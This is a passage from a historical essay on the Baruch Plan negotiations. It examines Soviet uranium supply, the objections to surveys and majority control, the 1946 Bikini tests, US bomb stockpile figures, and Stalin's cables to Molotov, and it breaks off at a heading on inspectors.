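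Moscow then turned to the countries under its influence. A secret agreement of November 1945 gave it the ore from Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, and a Soviet company called Wismut mined Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany. Historians later published these figures from Soviet records, here rounded to the nearest tonne of uranium:

| Source | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 50 | 129 | 183 | 279 |
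| Soviet zone of Germany (East Germany from October 1949) | 16 | 150 | 321 | 768 |
| Czechoslovakia | 18 | 49 | 103 | 147 |
| Bulgaria and Poland | 27 | 10 | 28 | 74 |

Total uranium output rose from about 110 tonnes in 1946 to nearly 1,270 in 1949. By then about three-fifths came from Saxony, which Groves had not included in his 1945 list of substantial deposits for Stimson.

American officials could have used these numbers to estimate when the Soviet Union would have a bomb and how many it could make. If a reactor yields 200 grams of plutonium from each tonne of uranium and a bomb needs six kilograms, each bomb takes 30 tonnes of uranium. A country that mines 110 tonnes a year can then make at most three or four bombs a year. It also has to fill its reactor before it gets any plutonium, and the first Soviet production reactor held about 150 tonnes. An American who learned the 1946 figure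 would have known that a Soviet bomb was still some years away, and might have seen less need to offer Moscow anything.

The United States and Britain had been trying to corner the market in uranium and thorium. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly set up the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy or control supplies outside their own territory. That autumn the Trust contracted for more than 1,500 tonnes of uranium oxide from the Belgian Congo, which contained more uranium than the whole Soviet bloc mined from 1946 to 1948. The Trust also sought thorium from Brazil and the Dutch East Indies. Sweden refused to sell it an option on Swedish ore but promised to control exports.

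In December 1945 Groves put the Trust countries' share of world uranium output at about 97 per cent. This figure can be misleading because it measured production from known mines, not the uranium in the ground. Uranium from Saxony alone would soon have made it badly out of date.

The Trust may not have stayed secret for long. In early 1947 Donald Maclean, a British diplomat and Soviet agent, became joint secretary of the committee that supervised it. Anyone in Moscow who read his reports would have seen the Americans proposing to put the world's uranium under international control while buying up as much of it as they could. The two policies were compatible, since an Authority would have taken over the Trust's supplies too, but the Trust gave the Americans a supply of uranium to rely on if the talks failed.

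The West would have given the Authority far more uranium than the Soviet Union would. But Washington already knew roughly what the Western mines held and very little about the Soviet ones, so it would have learned much more from the survey than Moscow would.

### An unfriendly majority

Gromyko (1947) set out the main Soviet case on 5 March 1947 in *Statement by the Soviet Representative on the Security Council*. He argued that a control body with unlimited rights could interfere in a country's economy at will. The Soviet people could not entrust their economy to the body's majority, he said, because it might make one-sided decisions and they could not count on its goodwill. He also accused the United States of seeking a world monopoly of atomic energy.

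Warren Austin replied for the United States on 10 March. According to *U.S. Refutes Soviet on Atomic Issue and Carries U.N.O* (1947), a report in New Zealand's Grey River Argus, he denied the charge of monopoly and called the Soviet alternative a constant incentive to distrust and war. The French and Chinese delegates added that Gromyko was criticising everyone else on the Council as well as the Americans. Every member except the Soviet Union and Poland favoured the American plan, according to the same report. This support made the plan look less like an American scheme, but it also gave Gromyko good reason to expect to be outvoted in a control body.

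Such a majority could have affected the Soviet economy through its decisions about mines and plants. The consultants had left some awkward questions open, including which mines the Authority should work when it did not need them all, and how an international agency would dispose of large amounts of power inside a national economy. They also wanted the Authority to consider "political and sociological factors which might make control difficult" in choosing where to operate. Control would have been more difficult in the Soviet Union than almost anywhere else, so a majority could have had a respectable reason for putting few plants there, even though the strategic balance required some.

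Hector McNeil, the British minister of state, answered this objection in the General Assembly on 4 November 1948. The United Nations' *157th plenary meeting* (1948) records him saying that nobody had explained how the United States could hold back Soviet atomic power without controlling the agency's decisions. He added that the UNAEC had not yet settled who would run the agency, and that Britain would guard its own interests as closely as the Soviet Union would. He conceded that his government would probably reject the final plan too if it did not share burdens and benefits equally.

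McNeil was right that the other members were not American puppets, but Britain and France could have voted for their own reasons and still outvoted the Soviet Union every time. The stronger reply to Gromyko is that the agency would have had little control over the Soviet economy. Oppenheimer had guessed that atomic power would need thirty to fifty years to matter much, so a hostile majority could not have seriously damaged Soviet electricity supplies for decades. Mining was a more immediate concern, because an agency that supervised uranium ore would also have had some influence over the other metals mined with it.

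### Quotas

The majority plan offered some protection against unfair decisions. Governments would write quotas for mining, production and the distribution of plants and fuel into the treaty, so the agency could not set them as it liked. The majority also wanted to use up comparable deposits in different countries at the same rate.

Suppose one country has 10,000 tonnes of good ore and another has 2,000, and the agency needs 600 tonnes a year. Under this rule it takes 500 tonnes a year from the first and 100 from the second, and both deposits last twenty years. Without the rule, it could take 200 tonnes a year from the first and 400 from the second. After five years the second country would have nothing left, while the first would still have 9,000 tonnes.

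Nobody could work out these quotas without knowing how much ore each country had, so the Soviet Union would have had to let in surveyors before the quotas could protect it.

Vyshinsky nevertheless praised quotas in the Assembly's 1948 debates. He suggested that a fair distribution of raw materials and atomic fuel between countries could make international ownership unnecessary and help end the deadlock. But the *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948) privately instructed the Soviet delegation to discuss quotas only to find out what the other powers thought, without implying that Moscow agreed. It objected mainly that quotas would not restrict the use of American bombs and would give the British and Americans an excuse to demand a control body, which would "certainly be turned into a tool of the Anglo-Americans against the USSR".

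The directive comes from Stalin's personal files, according to the Wilson Center, and has "approved" handwritten on it. It calls it a mistake to think that quotas could help fight off an agency with ownership rights. Vyshinsky had publicly made a similar argument for quotas, so the directive may have been meant to correct him. But the copy is dated only November 1948, so he may instead have been following the instructions and exploring. In either case, better quotas would probably not have won Soviet agreement that autumn.

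### Who else would have let the surveyors in?

According to a note in the State Department's published papers, Philip Jessup, the deputy American representative, told the Security Council in June 1948 that Moscow had refused the plan because it infringed sovereignty, not because it would not work. The 1936 Soviet constitution made all land, mines and mineral deposits state property, so even a limited foreign right to own ore would have been an exception to a basic rule of the Soviet system.

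But a government can agree to such an exception by treaty, and McNeil argued that giving up some sovereignty was part of international cooperation. Moscow itself showed little respect for other countries' sovereignty. Wismut, a Soviet-owned company run by a Soviet general, mined uranium ore in Germany and sent it to the Soviet Union. Czechoslovakia kept formal ownership of the Jáchymov mines but was not free to choose where to sell the uranium. Soviet leaders knew from this experience how much power a foreign mining organisation could have over its host country, which may have made them more afraid of allowing one into their own.

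Other governments shared the worry. Mr Ristić of Yugoslavia told the General Assembly that the plan would turn the agency into "a vast international espionage centre", free to interfere in every country's economy. Stalin had expelled the Yugoslav party from the Cominform, the Soviet bloc's organisation of communist parties, that June, so Ristić was hardly just following Moscow's orders. India, which had large thorium deposits, asked why the world should own uranium while oil stayed in private hands. Its delegate, Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, thought full inspection and control of production would be enough, and proposed that the Assembly approve the majority plan only "in substance". Brazil's delegate to the UNAEC had also resisted international ownership of ore in the ground. This opposition helps explain why the majority settled for international ownership of ore only after it was mined.

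Canada was more willing. McNaughton told the Assembly that his country had extensive deposits and would gain by developing them internationally. But Canada was in an unusually easy position, because it had chosen not to build a bomb and most of the people on the agency's board would have come from friendly countries.

The United States itself is the hardest case to judge, because the Senate never had a treaty to vote on. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in the summer of 1946, tightened secrecy but also provided that a later international agreement would override any conflicting part of the Act. The Act already made the government the owner of all fissile material in the country, so a treaty would have transferred that material from one public owner to another.

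On 2 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch's speech, the Senate agreed to accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice only if the United States could decide for itself which disputes were domestic. Senators who would not let foreign judges decide what counted as an American affair might well have objected to foreign geologists surveying ranches in Colorado or foreign managers running Oak Ridge. Truman could at least have told them that most members of Baruch's proposed agency were American allies, while Stalin could not have told his officials that most were Soviet allies.

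### What foreigners might have seen

The Soviet government may also have worried that surveyors would see things unrelated to uranium. No Soviet delegate said this at the UN, so the evidence is indirect. In February 1947 the government banned marriages between Soviet citizens and foreigners. On 9 June, two days before Gromyko proposed international inspection to the UNAEC, it issued a harsh new decree on revealing state secrets. The official list of secrets covered much ordinary economic information, including mineral reserves.

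Much of the atomic programme also depended on prisoners. They helped build the plutonium plant in the Urals, and some mined uranium in Kolyma, in the far north-east. A geologist surveying the ore there would have seen the camps.

The Soviet Union did admit some foreigners. In 1946 it let a United Nations relief mission under an American, Marshall MacDuffie, work in Ukraine, which badly needed food and equipment. But the mission was small and relied on Soviet officials to get around. Similarly, the inspectors Gromyko offered would have visited plants the government had already declared. The surveyors in the majority plan would have had much more freedom to choose where to go, and that freedom was probably the hardest thing for a police state to allow.

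### A map for bombers

The most serious Soviet objection was military. In 1948 Vyshinsky told the Assembly that the plan would give the inspectors, and through them American commanders, a complete map of military targets in the Soviet Union. He drew on a new book by the British physicist Patrick Blackett, who won a Nobel Prize that year. McNeil read a passage from the book aloud to attack it. Blackett had argued that while the Americans had atomic bombs and openly treated them as a normal weapon of war, Soviet commanders would rightly regard the secrecy of their industrial sites as "a considerable military asset". The Americans, he argued, would be no worse off if the Soviet government acquired "a target map of America".

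McNeil found this astonishing. He complained that it rewarded secrecy, "if not dishonesty", since anyone could photograph American military installations and Soviet diplomats could travel freely in the United States. He was exaggerating, because guards and fences surrounded Oak Ridge and Hanford, but the American government had published their locations in the Smyth Report of 1945. His reply therefore supported Blackett's point that an open country had much less to lose from a survey than a closed one.

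The danger was real, though Vyshinsky overstated it. American plans for atomic war were mainly plans to bomb cities, and bombers could find Moscow or Leningrad without a uranium survey. For much of the rest of the country, American planners relied on reconnaissance photographs captured from the Germans, which covered mostly the west. During the war the Soviet government had moved many factories east, and it was building its plutonium plant in the Urals, at a place that did not appear on maps. Surveyors in the Urals could hardly have missed a building site with tens of thousands of workers. If the treaty had then collapsed, the United States would have known where to bomb the plant.

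Political scientists now call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an arms agreement needs enough monitoring to show that a country is keeping its word, but the same monitoring may help a rival attack it. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring can reassure one side without leaving the other too vulnerable. They apply the idea to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

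The argument fits the dispute over surveys well. The majority thought the visits Moscow offered in June 1947 were too weak to expose undeclared plants, and Moscow thought the surveys the majority wanted would reveal too much. There may have been no level of monitoring that both would accept. The consultants had made the problem harder by putting the most intrusive work at the start, when the United States would still have had all its bombs.

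Different terms might have brought the two sides closer. Blackett's argument depended on the American stockpile, so a survey would have been less dangerous if the United States had already given up most of its bombs or stored them where it could not use them quickly. Surveyors from neutral countries could have checked the ore and given the agency tonnages without exact locations. But the Americans would then have had to trust totals they could not check, and Soviet officials would have had to believe that the surveyors were neutral, when Vyshinsky spoke as if UN inspectors and the American general staff were the same people.

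The trade-off does not explain the objections to foreign ownership and majority votes, which concerned who would make decisions rather than what inspectors might learn. And it best explains the behaviour of a government that would keep an agreement if it could do so safely. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. If he meant to finish it whatever he signed, he had a simpler reason to keep the surveyors out, since they might have found the programme.

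## Did the United States keep making and testing bombs while it negotiated?

The United States exploded two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, while the UNAEC was first discussing Baruch's plan. It also kept making bombs, which the plan allowed until controls were working. Truman had said publicly that production was continuing, but the number of bombs was one of the government's most closely guarded secrets.

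### Ships against the bomb

The tests grew out of an argument about whether navies had a future. On 25 August 1945 Senator Brien McMahon called for testing the bomb on captured Japanese ships, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Operation Crossroads*. Leaders of the Army Air Forces also wanted to sink the ships with the bomb, because they thought air power was making fleets obsolete. The Navy wanted to show that its ships could survive. In October its chief, Admiral Ernest King, proposed larger tests that would include surplus American ships and explosions in the air and under water.

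Truman approved a plan for three bomb tests on 10 January 1946. Admiral William Blandy, who commanded the tests, described the plan, which he called Operation Crossroads, to a Senate committee on 24 January, the day the General Assembly created the UNAEC. The Navy chose Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, and moved its 167 inhabitants to another atoll where food and water were short. It then anchored more than ninety surplus and captured ships in the lagoon. For the first test, crews put 204 goats, 200 pigs and 5,000 rats on board in place of sailors (Jacobs, 2022, *Learning the Wrong Lessons from Hiroshima*). About 42,000 people took part in the operation.

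The first Operation Crossroads explosion was due on 15 May. Senator Scott Lucas objected to a "grandiose display of atomic power", and other critics thought it would send the wrong signal while Washington was discussing control at the UN. Truman postponed it to 1 July. The National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016) attributes the delay to the conflict with the UN talks, although the public explanation was that members of Congress wanted to attend.

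If the first test was postponed for diplomatic reasons, the new date was a poor choice. The UNAEC had not yet met in mid-May, when the test was originally due. The new date, 1 July, came seventeen days after Baruch's speech, when Evatt's subcommittee was about to start work. The second bomb exploded at Bikini on the morning of 25 July, when it was still 24 July in New York, the day Gromyko rejected the American plan.

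### The two explosions

For the first test, called Able, a bomber dropped a plutonium bomb like the one used on Nagasaki, which exploded above the ships with a force of about 23,000 tons of TNT. It missed its target by 1,500 to 2,000 feet and destroyed a ship full of measuring instruments. The explosion sank five ships and damaged about 40 others. Reporters watching from 20 miles away felt almost nothing and treated the test as a failure. But a board set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, concluded that radiation from the first flash would have killed the crew of every ship within a mile.

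The second bomb, Baker, was about as powerful but exploded under water. It threw up a column of about a million tons of water, which fell back and drenched the ships in radioactive spray. Nine ships eventually sank. The board wrote that the contaminated ships "became radioactive stoves" and would have killed everyone aboard. Experts had predicted contamination months earlier, but not how intense it would be. Blandy sent crews to clean the ships until his radiation safety adviser, Stafford Warren, persuaded him to stop on 10 August.

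Blandy still wanted to hold the third test, deep under water, in the spring of 1947. Groves urged the Joint Chiefs to cancel it because it would take staff away from Los Alamos, and he wanted "nothing [to] interfere with our concentration of effort on the atomic weapons stockpile". The Joint Chiefs agreed and postponed the test indefinitely to help the weapons programme, not the talks.

### What people said at the time

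The Federation of American Scientists, which represented many scientists from Los Alamos, called the tests "purely military, not scientific". Oppenheimer wrote to Truman in May that models and laboratory work could provide much of the same information. He thought damage to ships was a trivial question, since the bomb's main use was against cities. He also doubted that a purely military test was appropriate when plans for eliminating atomic weapons had only just begun. Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist" in a note to Acheson. Conant, by contrast, told a meeting at the Council on Foreign Relations that the Russians were more likely to agree to effective control "if we keep our strength and continue to produce atomic bombs".

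The American government invited two observers from each of the other eleven countries on the UNAEC. The Soviet Union sent Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist, and Semyon Alexandrov, a mining expert who was in charge of obtaining uranium for the Soviet bomb project. A third Soviet witness, a naval captain, came with the press.

On the observers' ship, the two Soviet officials said they "would have none of" the Baruch Plan because it left the United States too powerful. When an American reminded them that his country had promised to destroy its bombs, they answered, "But we don't believe you." Some other foreign observers also disliked that the United States would keep its monopoly until controls were in place. Alexandrov told Paul Galtsoff, a Russian-born American biologist, that the tests were meant "to frighten the Soviets" but that the Soviets were "not afraid".

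These remarks come from American intelligence reports, and Galtsoff suspected that Alexandrov was bluffing on instructions. The remarks are therefore better evidence of what Soviet officials wanted Americans to hear than of what those officials believed. In reports to Moscow, summarised in a memorandum for Molotov, the observers expressed "general disappointment" with the first explosion. Wellerstein (2016) adds in *Operation Crossroads at 70* that Lavrenty Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project, received Meshcheryakov's long report and summarised it for Stalin.

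*Pravda* wrote in early July that the first test had done more damage to American talk of atomic disarmament than to a few old warships. The Yugoslav newspaper *Politika* accused the United States of carrying an atomic bomb in place of Theodore Roosevelt's big stick. *Time* reported that the accusation came after the Americans had shown a film of the tests in Paris, where delegates were negotiating peace treaties with Germany's wartime allies.

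### Pressure or rivalry?

Some later writers also see the tests as a threat. Makhijani's *The Atom Bomb visits Bikini* describes them as a demonstration of what Baruch's "condign punishments" might look like. But the tests cannot have been designed for that purpose, because Truman approved them two months before he appointed Baruch, and senior officers had been discussing them since the previous summer, before the government had settled on any policy for international control.

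The historian Lloyd Graybar titled his 1986 article "The 1946 Atomic Bomb Tests: Atomic Diplomacy or Bureaucratic Infighting?" There is plenty of evidence of infighting between the armed services. After Able, naval officers stressed how many ships were still afloat, and an army engineer on Groves's staff wrote that the officers were "grasping at straws". An air force general planned to blame the miss on a badly made bomb, but Wellerstein finds it more plausible that the bomber's crew used the wrong weather information.

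Rivalry explains why the services wanted the tests, but not why Truman let them go ahead during the negotiations. He had already postponed them once and could have done so again. Conant's remark about production suggests that some of Truman's advisers thought a show of strength would help. The film went first to Paris and Moscow at the State Department's request, so at least some officials wanted foreign governments to see it. Most likely, the tests arose from a quarrel between the services and went ahead because the administration expected them to do little diplomatic harm and perhaps some good.

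### How many bombs there were

The American government kept its early stockpile figures secret for decades. The official figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The higher estimates come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table reposted by the Indian disarmament group CNDP. The two sources may use different definitions of a complete bomb.

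| Year | Bombs in the stockpile (official) | Bombs built (official) | Bombs in the stockpile (higher estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 235 |

The historian David Rosenberg dated the official stockpile figures for 1946 to 1948 to the middle of each year. If he was right, the United States had nine bombs just before the tests and seven just after them. *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program* (Anders, Holl and colleagues, 1983) estimates that the country had enough parts for seven bombs in April 1947. So the stockpile may hardly have grown during the nine months when the negotiations were most active. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces had asked for at least 123 bombs.

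Even these bombs were not ready to use, because they were kept as parts that a trained team needed about two days to put together. In April 1947 none was assembled, the civilian teams that had done the work had broken up, and the military teams replacing them had not finished their training. Each bomb also needed an initiator, a small device that released neutrons to start the chain reaction. Initiators contained polonium, half of which decays every 138 days. Only about a sixth is left after a year, so the Americans had to keep making new initiators to keep their old bombs usable.

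The main trouble was with the three reactors at Hanford. Hewlett and Duncan explain in *Atomic Shield* that running the reactors had made their graphite blocks expand, which bent the tubes that held the uranium and cooling water. Engineers feared that all three might fail within a few years. Early in 1946 the Army shut down the oldest to keep it in reserve and ran the other two at reduced power to make them last longer. Plutonium production fell to a fraction of its wartime rate. The plants that extracted the plutonium also sent the leftover uranium into waste tanks, although ore was scarce.

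Oak Ridge was running well, but during the war its uranium-235 had gone only into the inefficient gun-type bomb. Los Alamos had lost most of its well-known scientists. In early 1947 Oppenheimer concluded from the reports he had seen that there had been "no real exploration of new weapons" since the war.

The slow pace was due to technical problems and poor organisation, not a decision to help the talks. The stockpile began to grow quickly only in 1948, after engineers had dealt with the problems at Hanford and a new series of tests had shown that more efficient designs worked. By then the UNAEC was about to report a stalemate.

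### A number that nobody wrote down

Very few Americans knew how many bombs there were. When Oppenheimer's committee of scientific advisers asked for the figure in February 1947, its members closed their notebooks before an official recited it. On 3 April Lilienthal, who now ran the American atomic programme, gave Truman a written report that left the number blank, and told him the figure aloud. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the president was visibly shocked.

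The secrecy made the United States look stronger than it was. A Soviet official who did not know the total must have thought that a country that used two atomic bombs on old warships had plenty. Wellerstein estimates that the tests used about a fifth of the arsenal. While *Pravda* was complaining about American production, American military leaders worried that they had too few bombs, and in the spring of 1947 they told Truman that the supply was "not adequate to meet the security requirements of the United States".

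Washington had good reason to hide how weak it was, since it was relying on the bomb to offset the large Soviet armies in Europe. But secrecy meant it could not reassure Moscow by pointing out how slowly it was making bombs. Secrecy also weakens Conant's argument for continuing production, because a few more bombs could hardly have put extra pressure on a Soviet government that did not know how many the Americans were making.

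American officials were trying to judge Soviet strength from scraps of information. A member of Baruch's delegation told Byrnes that, according to intelligence reports, Alexandrov's remarks at Bikini showed that the Soviet Union lacked good, easily mined uranium deposits. Soviet ore was indeed scarce in 1946, but the Americans could not have learned from this how much would soon come from Saxony.

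The Joint Chiefs' board finished its final report on the tests in 1947. It wanted the United States to stay ahead in atomic weapons, and it proposed that Congress define in advance when the president could strike an enemy that was preparing an atomic attack. The board suggested that even making fissile material, which the United States was doing itself, might justify a strike. Officials kept the report secret until 1975, so it cannot have influenced Soviet policy unless spies obtained it.

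### The Atomic Energy Act

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which McMahon had sponsored, on 1 August 1946, a week after the second test. The act moved the atomic programme from the Army to a civilian body, the United States Atomic Energy Commission (separate from the UNAEC), which started work in January 1947 under Lilienthal. The president would decide at least once a year how much fissile material and how many bombs to make.

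The Act also barred the government from exchanging information on the industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It tightly restricted information about weapons and fissile material too. The Agreed Declaration had already made sharing industrial knowledge depend on safeguards, but the Act required both houses of Congress to agree that the safeguards were effective. A treaty could have overridden this rule, but a less formal exchange during the negotiations could not.

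Britain lost access as well, even though its scientists had helped to build the bomb. In the Hyde Park note of 1944, Roosevelt had promised Churchill that the two countries would keep working together after the war. Congress did not know about the note when it passed the Act. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb, and the Americans resumed only a limited exchange of information a year later. A Soviet official could reasonably have doubted that Congress would give the Soviet Union what it had refused an ally.

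### Could the United States have stopped?

Stimson had proposed a mutual halt to bomb production in September 1945. Baruch's staff considered a halt again in October 1946, after his aide Franklin Lindsay talked privately with the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev. According to the Department of Energy, Sobolev showed no interest in Baruch's proposals and said his government wanted to be free of outside control. Lindsay concluded that stopping production would "in no way" persuade the Russians to accept inspection. He was too pessimistic about inspection, since Moscow offered a limited form of it eight months later even though the United States had not stopped production. But he had good reason to doubt that a halt alone would win Soviet agreement to the American plan.

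A short halt in production would have left the United States with only a few fewer bombs. The official figures suggest that it made between four and six from mid-1946 to mid-1947, depending on whether they allow for the two it exploded at Bikini. Stopping for the last six months of 1946 would have meant two or three fewer bombs, about as many as it used in the tests. It would also have answered *Pravda*'s complaint. But the loss would have grown quickly if the halt had continued, reaching more than 150 bombs by mid-1949.

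Truman could have ordered a halt without a treaty, because he controlled production both before and after the Act. A halt would even have extended the life of the Hanford reactors. Stopping Oak Ridge would have been harder, because managers there feared that a walkout of even a few hours might permanently damage the membrane enrichment plant. The Americans might have had to keep the plant running and store the uranium, perhaps under international guard.

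The Soviet government would still have wanted proof. Visitors could easily have confirmed that a reactor was shut down, because a working one gives off enormous heat and needs a constant flow of cooling water. They would not have had to measure its plutonium or learn how many bombs the United States had. But after August 1946, Truman would probably have needed Congress's consent to let them in. The Americans could not have checked a matching Soviet promise, because they did not know where the Soviet plants were being built.

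The bombs' initiators would have made verification harder because they needed fresh polonium, which came from reactors. If the Americans had shut down all three reactors at Hanford, their existing bombs would have become unreliable within about a year. To keep the bombs working, they would have had to leave at least one reactor running, and inspectors would have had to make sure that it was not also producing plutonium for new bombs.

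## Why did Stalin refuse?

A halt in American production could have helped only if Stalin was open to a deal, and nobody has found a record of him weighing the American plan on its merits. The closest thing is a small set of cables and directives from his personal files in a Moscow archive. The historian Sergey Radchenko obtained them, and the Wilson Center published them in 2020. Most date from the last three months of 1946. They exist largely because Stalin, who signed as "Druzhkov", was on holiday in Sochi while Molotov was in New York, and the two men had to write to each other.

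Stalin and Molotov discussed these issues in person as well as by cable. In *Cable Nos. 97-98, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* (1946), Molotov outlined a speech on the veto, the bomb and disarmament "as we spoke about during my stay in Chernaya Rechka". They may have settled their view of Baruch's plan in that conversation, but the published papers contain no record of it, and nothing from June 1946, when Gromyko presented his convention. Gromyko's delegation evidently got its instructions partly from the committee building the Soviet bomb, so if a fuller explanation exists, it may be in that committee's files. For now, historians have to infer Stalin's motives from his orders, his public statements and his instructions to Molotov.

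### A programme already under way

Stalin's crash programme was almost ten months old when Baruch presented his plan. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that created a nine-man Special Committee under Beria. The committee was to find uranium at home and in countries such as Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, build the plants and produce an atomic bomb. Beria also took charge of all atomic espionage. Molotov, who would run the diplomacy, was one of five people who received the full text, so he knew about the programme from the start.

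Soviet interest in the bomb predated the decree. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* is the standard history, says a secret British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow in October 1941 through John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union. Nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and partly because Beria suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942.

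Historians differ on how much the Soviet bomb project owed to spies. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, write that the intelligence reports led the Kremlin to take more interest in its own nuclear scientists. Holloway stresses how good those scientists already were. In 1941 two of them calculated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. Holloway thinks Soviet scientists could have built one without the intelligence, though more slowly.

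The Soviet project stayed small until Hiroshima. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. By 1951, according to official figures that Holloway cites, more than 600,000 people worked for the programme in some way, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in eastern Europe. The historian Vladislav Zubok, cited by Zaidi and Dafoe, estimated that the programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one. The Soviet Union paid for it after a war that had killed 26 or 27 million of its people.

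On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly created the UNAEC, with Soviet support. The following evening Stalin met Kurchatov for an hour, with Beria and Molotov present. According to *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1946), Stalin said that small-scale work was not worth the effort and that the project should proceed "on a Russian scale", without looking for the cheapest methods. He wanted scientists to have country houses and cars. He also asked for a list of what would speed up the work.

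In June 1946, two days after Gromyko proposed that no country should make atomic weapons, the Soviet government ordered two kinds of atomic bomb. *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946), which bears Stalin's name, called them "jet engines" for secrecy. It gave a new design bureau until 1 January 1948 to have a plutonium bomb ready for testing, and until 1 June 1948 for a uranium one. The bureau missed the first deadline by almost 20 months. The resolution also assigned it up to 100 square kilometres of a nature reserve, a railway carriage and a library of 5,000 books. The scientists must have started preparing such a detailed plan before Baruch's speech, so the order was probably not a response to it.

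On 25 December 1946 Kurchatov's laboratory in Moscow started the first Soviet reactor, F-1. Five days later the Soviet delegate abstained on the UNAEC's report. F-1 was too small to supply a bomb, but it showed the engineers that their design for a much larger reactor in the Urals should work.

### The cables of autumn 1946

Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation to the UNAEC, wrote to Molotov and Beria on 12 October 1946 to complain about the delegation's tactics. He thought the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject any kind of verification, and he urged the government to replace its "passive defense" with something more active.

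About two weeks later (26 October according to the archive, 28 October according to Holloway), Stalin answered written questions from Hugh Baillie, president of the news agency United Press. Baillie asked how best to control atomic energy and how much sovereignty a country should give up to do so. In *Answers to the Questions of Mr. H. Bailey* (1946), Stalin replied only that "strict international control is necessary" and ignored the part about sovereignty. In London, The Spectator (1946) called the answer satisfactory but surprising, since Molotov still seemed to reject such control.

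Holloway, in his guide to the papers for the Wilson Center, presumes that the answer was connected to Skobel'tsyn's letter. This is plausible, but if the letter had changed Soviet policy by late October, Molotov's speech should have reflected it. On 27 October Molotov sent Stalin four points for the General Assembly to adopt:

- a general reduction of armaments was necessary;
- its first priority should be a ban on producing and using atomic energy for military purposes;
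- the Security Council should put both into practice;
- all governments should help the Council to do so.

Stalin approved the text, and Molotov presented it on 29 October without mentioning control, although Stalin had just told the press that control was essential.

Molotov changed course on 7 November. In *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* (1946), he reported that the American delegate and newspapers were "bombarding" the Soviet proposals because they contained nothing about international control. He therefore suggested adding a fifth point, which would set up permanent control under the Security Council, with special inspection bodies, and noted that earlier Soviet drafts on disarmament had included something similar. He did not claim that inspectors would make the ban work better or make the Soviet Union safer.

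Two days later Stalin agreed. In *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov* (1946), he asked for a separate control system for atomic energy, because a ban on atomic weapons "can and should" have constant control. He wanted control over other weapons to stop once countries had made their cuts, since by then it would be "not to our advantage".

Holloway's guide mentions only this comment, but Stalin made others. He wanted the reductions to cover navies and air forces as well as armies. He also thought it would be better not to write a Soviet proposal on control. Molotov could instead add the American one to his own text and call the result a "Russian-American proposal", though Stalin left the choice to Molotov.

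Molotov then drafted a point calling for two control commissions, one for disarmament in general and one for the atomic ban. In *Cable Nos. 423-424, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* (1946), he advised leaving out the words that showed the disarmament commission would be temporary, because they would make the Soviet position easier to criticise. He added that they could raise the issue later in the Security Council. Stalin's reply, *2151, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov* (1946), consisted of a reference number and "I agree". On 3 December Molotov accepted an American draft resolution on disarmament as a basis, and the Assembly's unanimous resolution of 14 December included most of the wording he wanted.

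These exchanges were about how to word Assembly resolutions. None of the cables between the two men discusses the Atomic Development Authority, foreign ownership of plants or the order in which each side would make concessions.

Stalin had at least two chances to consider the American plan itself that autumn. On 18 November Smith, the American ambassador, told Vladimir Dekanozov, a deputy foreign minister, that he had discussed atomic control with Truman and wanted to hear Stalin's views. Dekanozov passed this on in *Cable No. 641, Dekanozov to Cde. Stalin* (1946), but the collection includes no answer. Gromyko later sent Moscow the text of Baruch's December proposals. The copy in Stalin's files is marked as received at half past midnight on 19 December, one day before the UNAEC accepted the principles. The published translation records no comment from him.

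### Did he simply want a bomb?

The best-documented explanation is that Stalin had decided to build a bomb and would have refused any agreement that stopped him. The August decree, Kurchatov's notes and the June resolution are all consistent with this. Forty years later, Gromyko was sure that Stalin would never have abandoned his own bomb, a judgement that his son published in 2009 and the Wilson Center quotes.

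Stalin could have hoped for an agreement and still built a bomb in case the talks failed. The United States also kept making bombs while it negotiated, and few people would take that alone as proof that it never meant to give them up. The Soviet programme shows that Stalin wanted a bomb if there was no agreement. An order to slow the work, or a paper setting out what he would accept in return for stopping, would suggest that he was also prepared to trade it away. Historians have published thousands of pages on the Soviet project since the 1990s, and nobody has reported finding either.

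Gromyko also said that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If this was the reason for the refusal, Stalin might have acted differently had he expected the Americans to disarm. Gromyko was in a good position to know his own instructions, but he was recalling the private thoughts of a man who had been dead for more than thirty years. His account also made Moscow look better by putting part of the blame on Truman.

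### Inspectors

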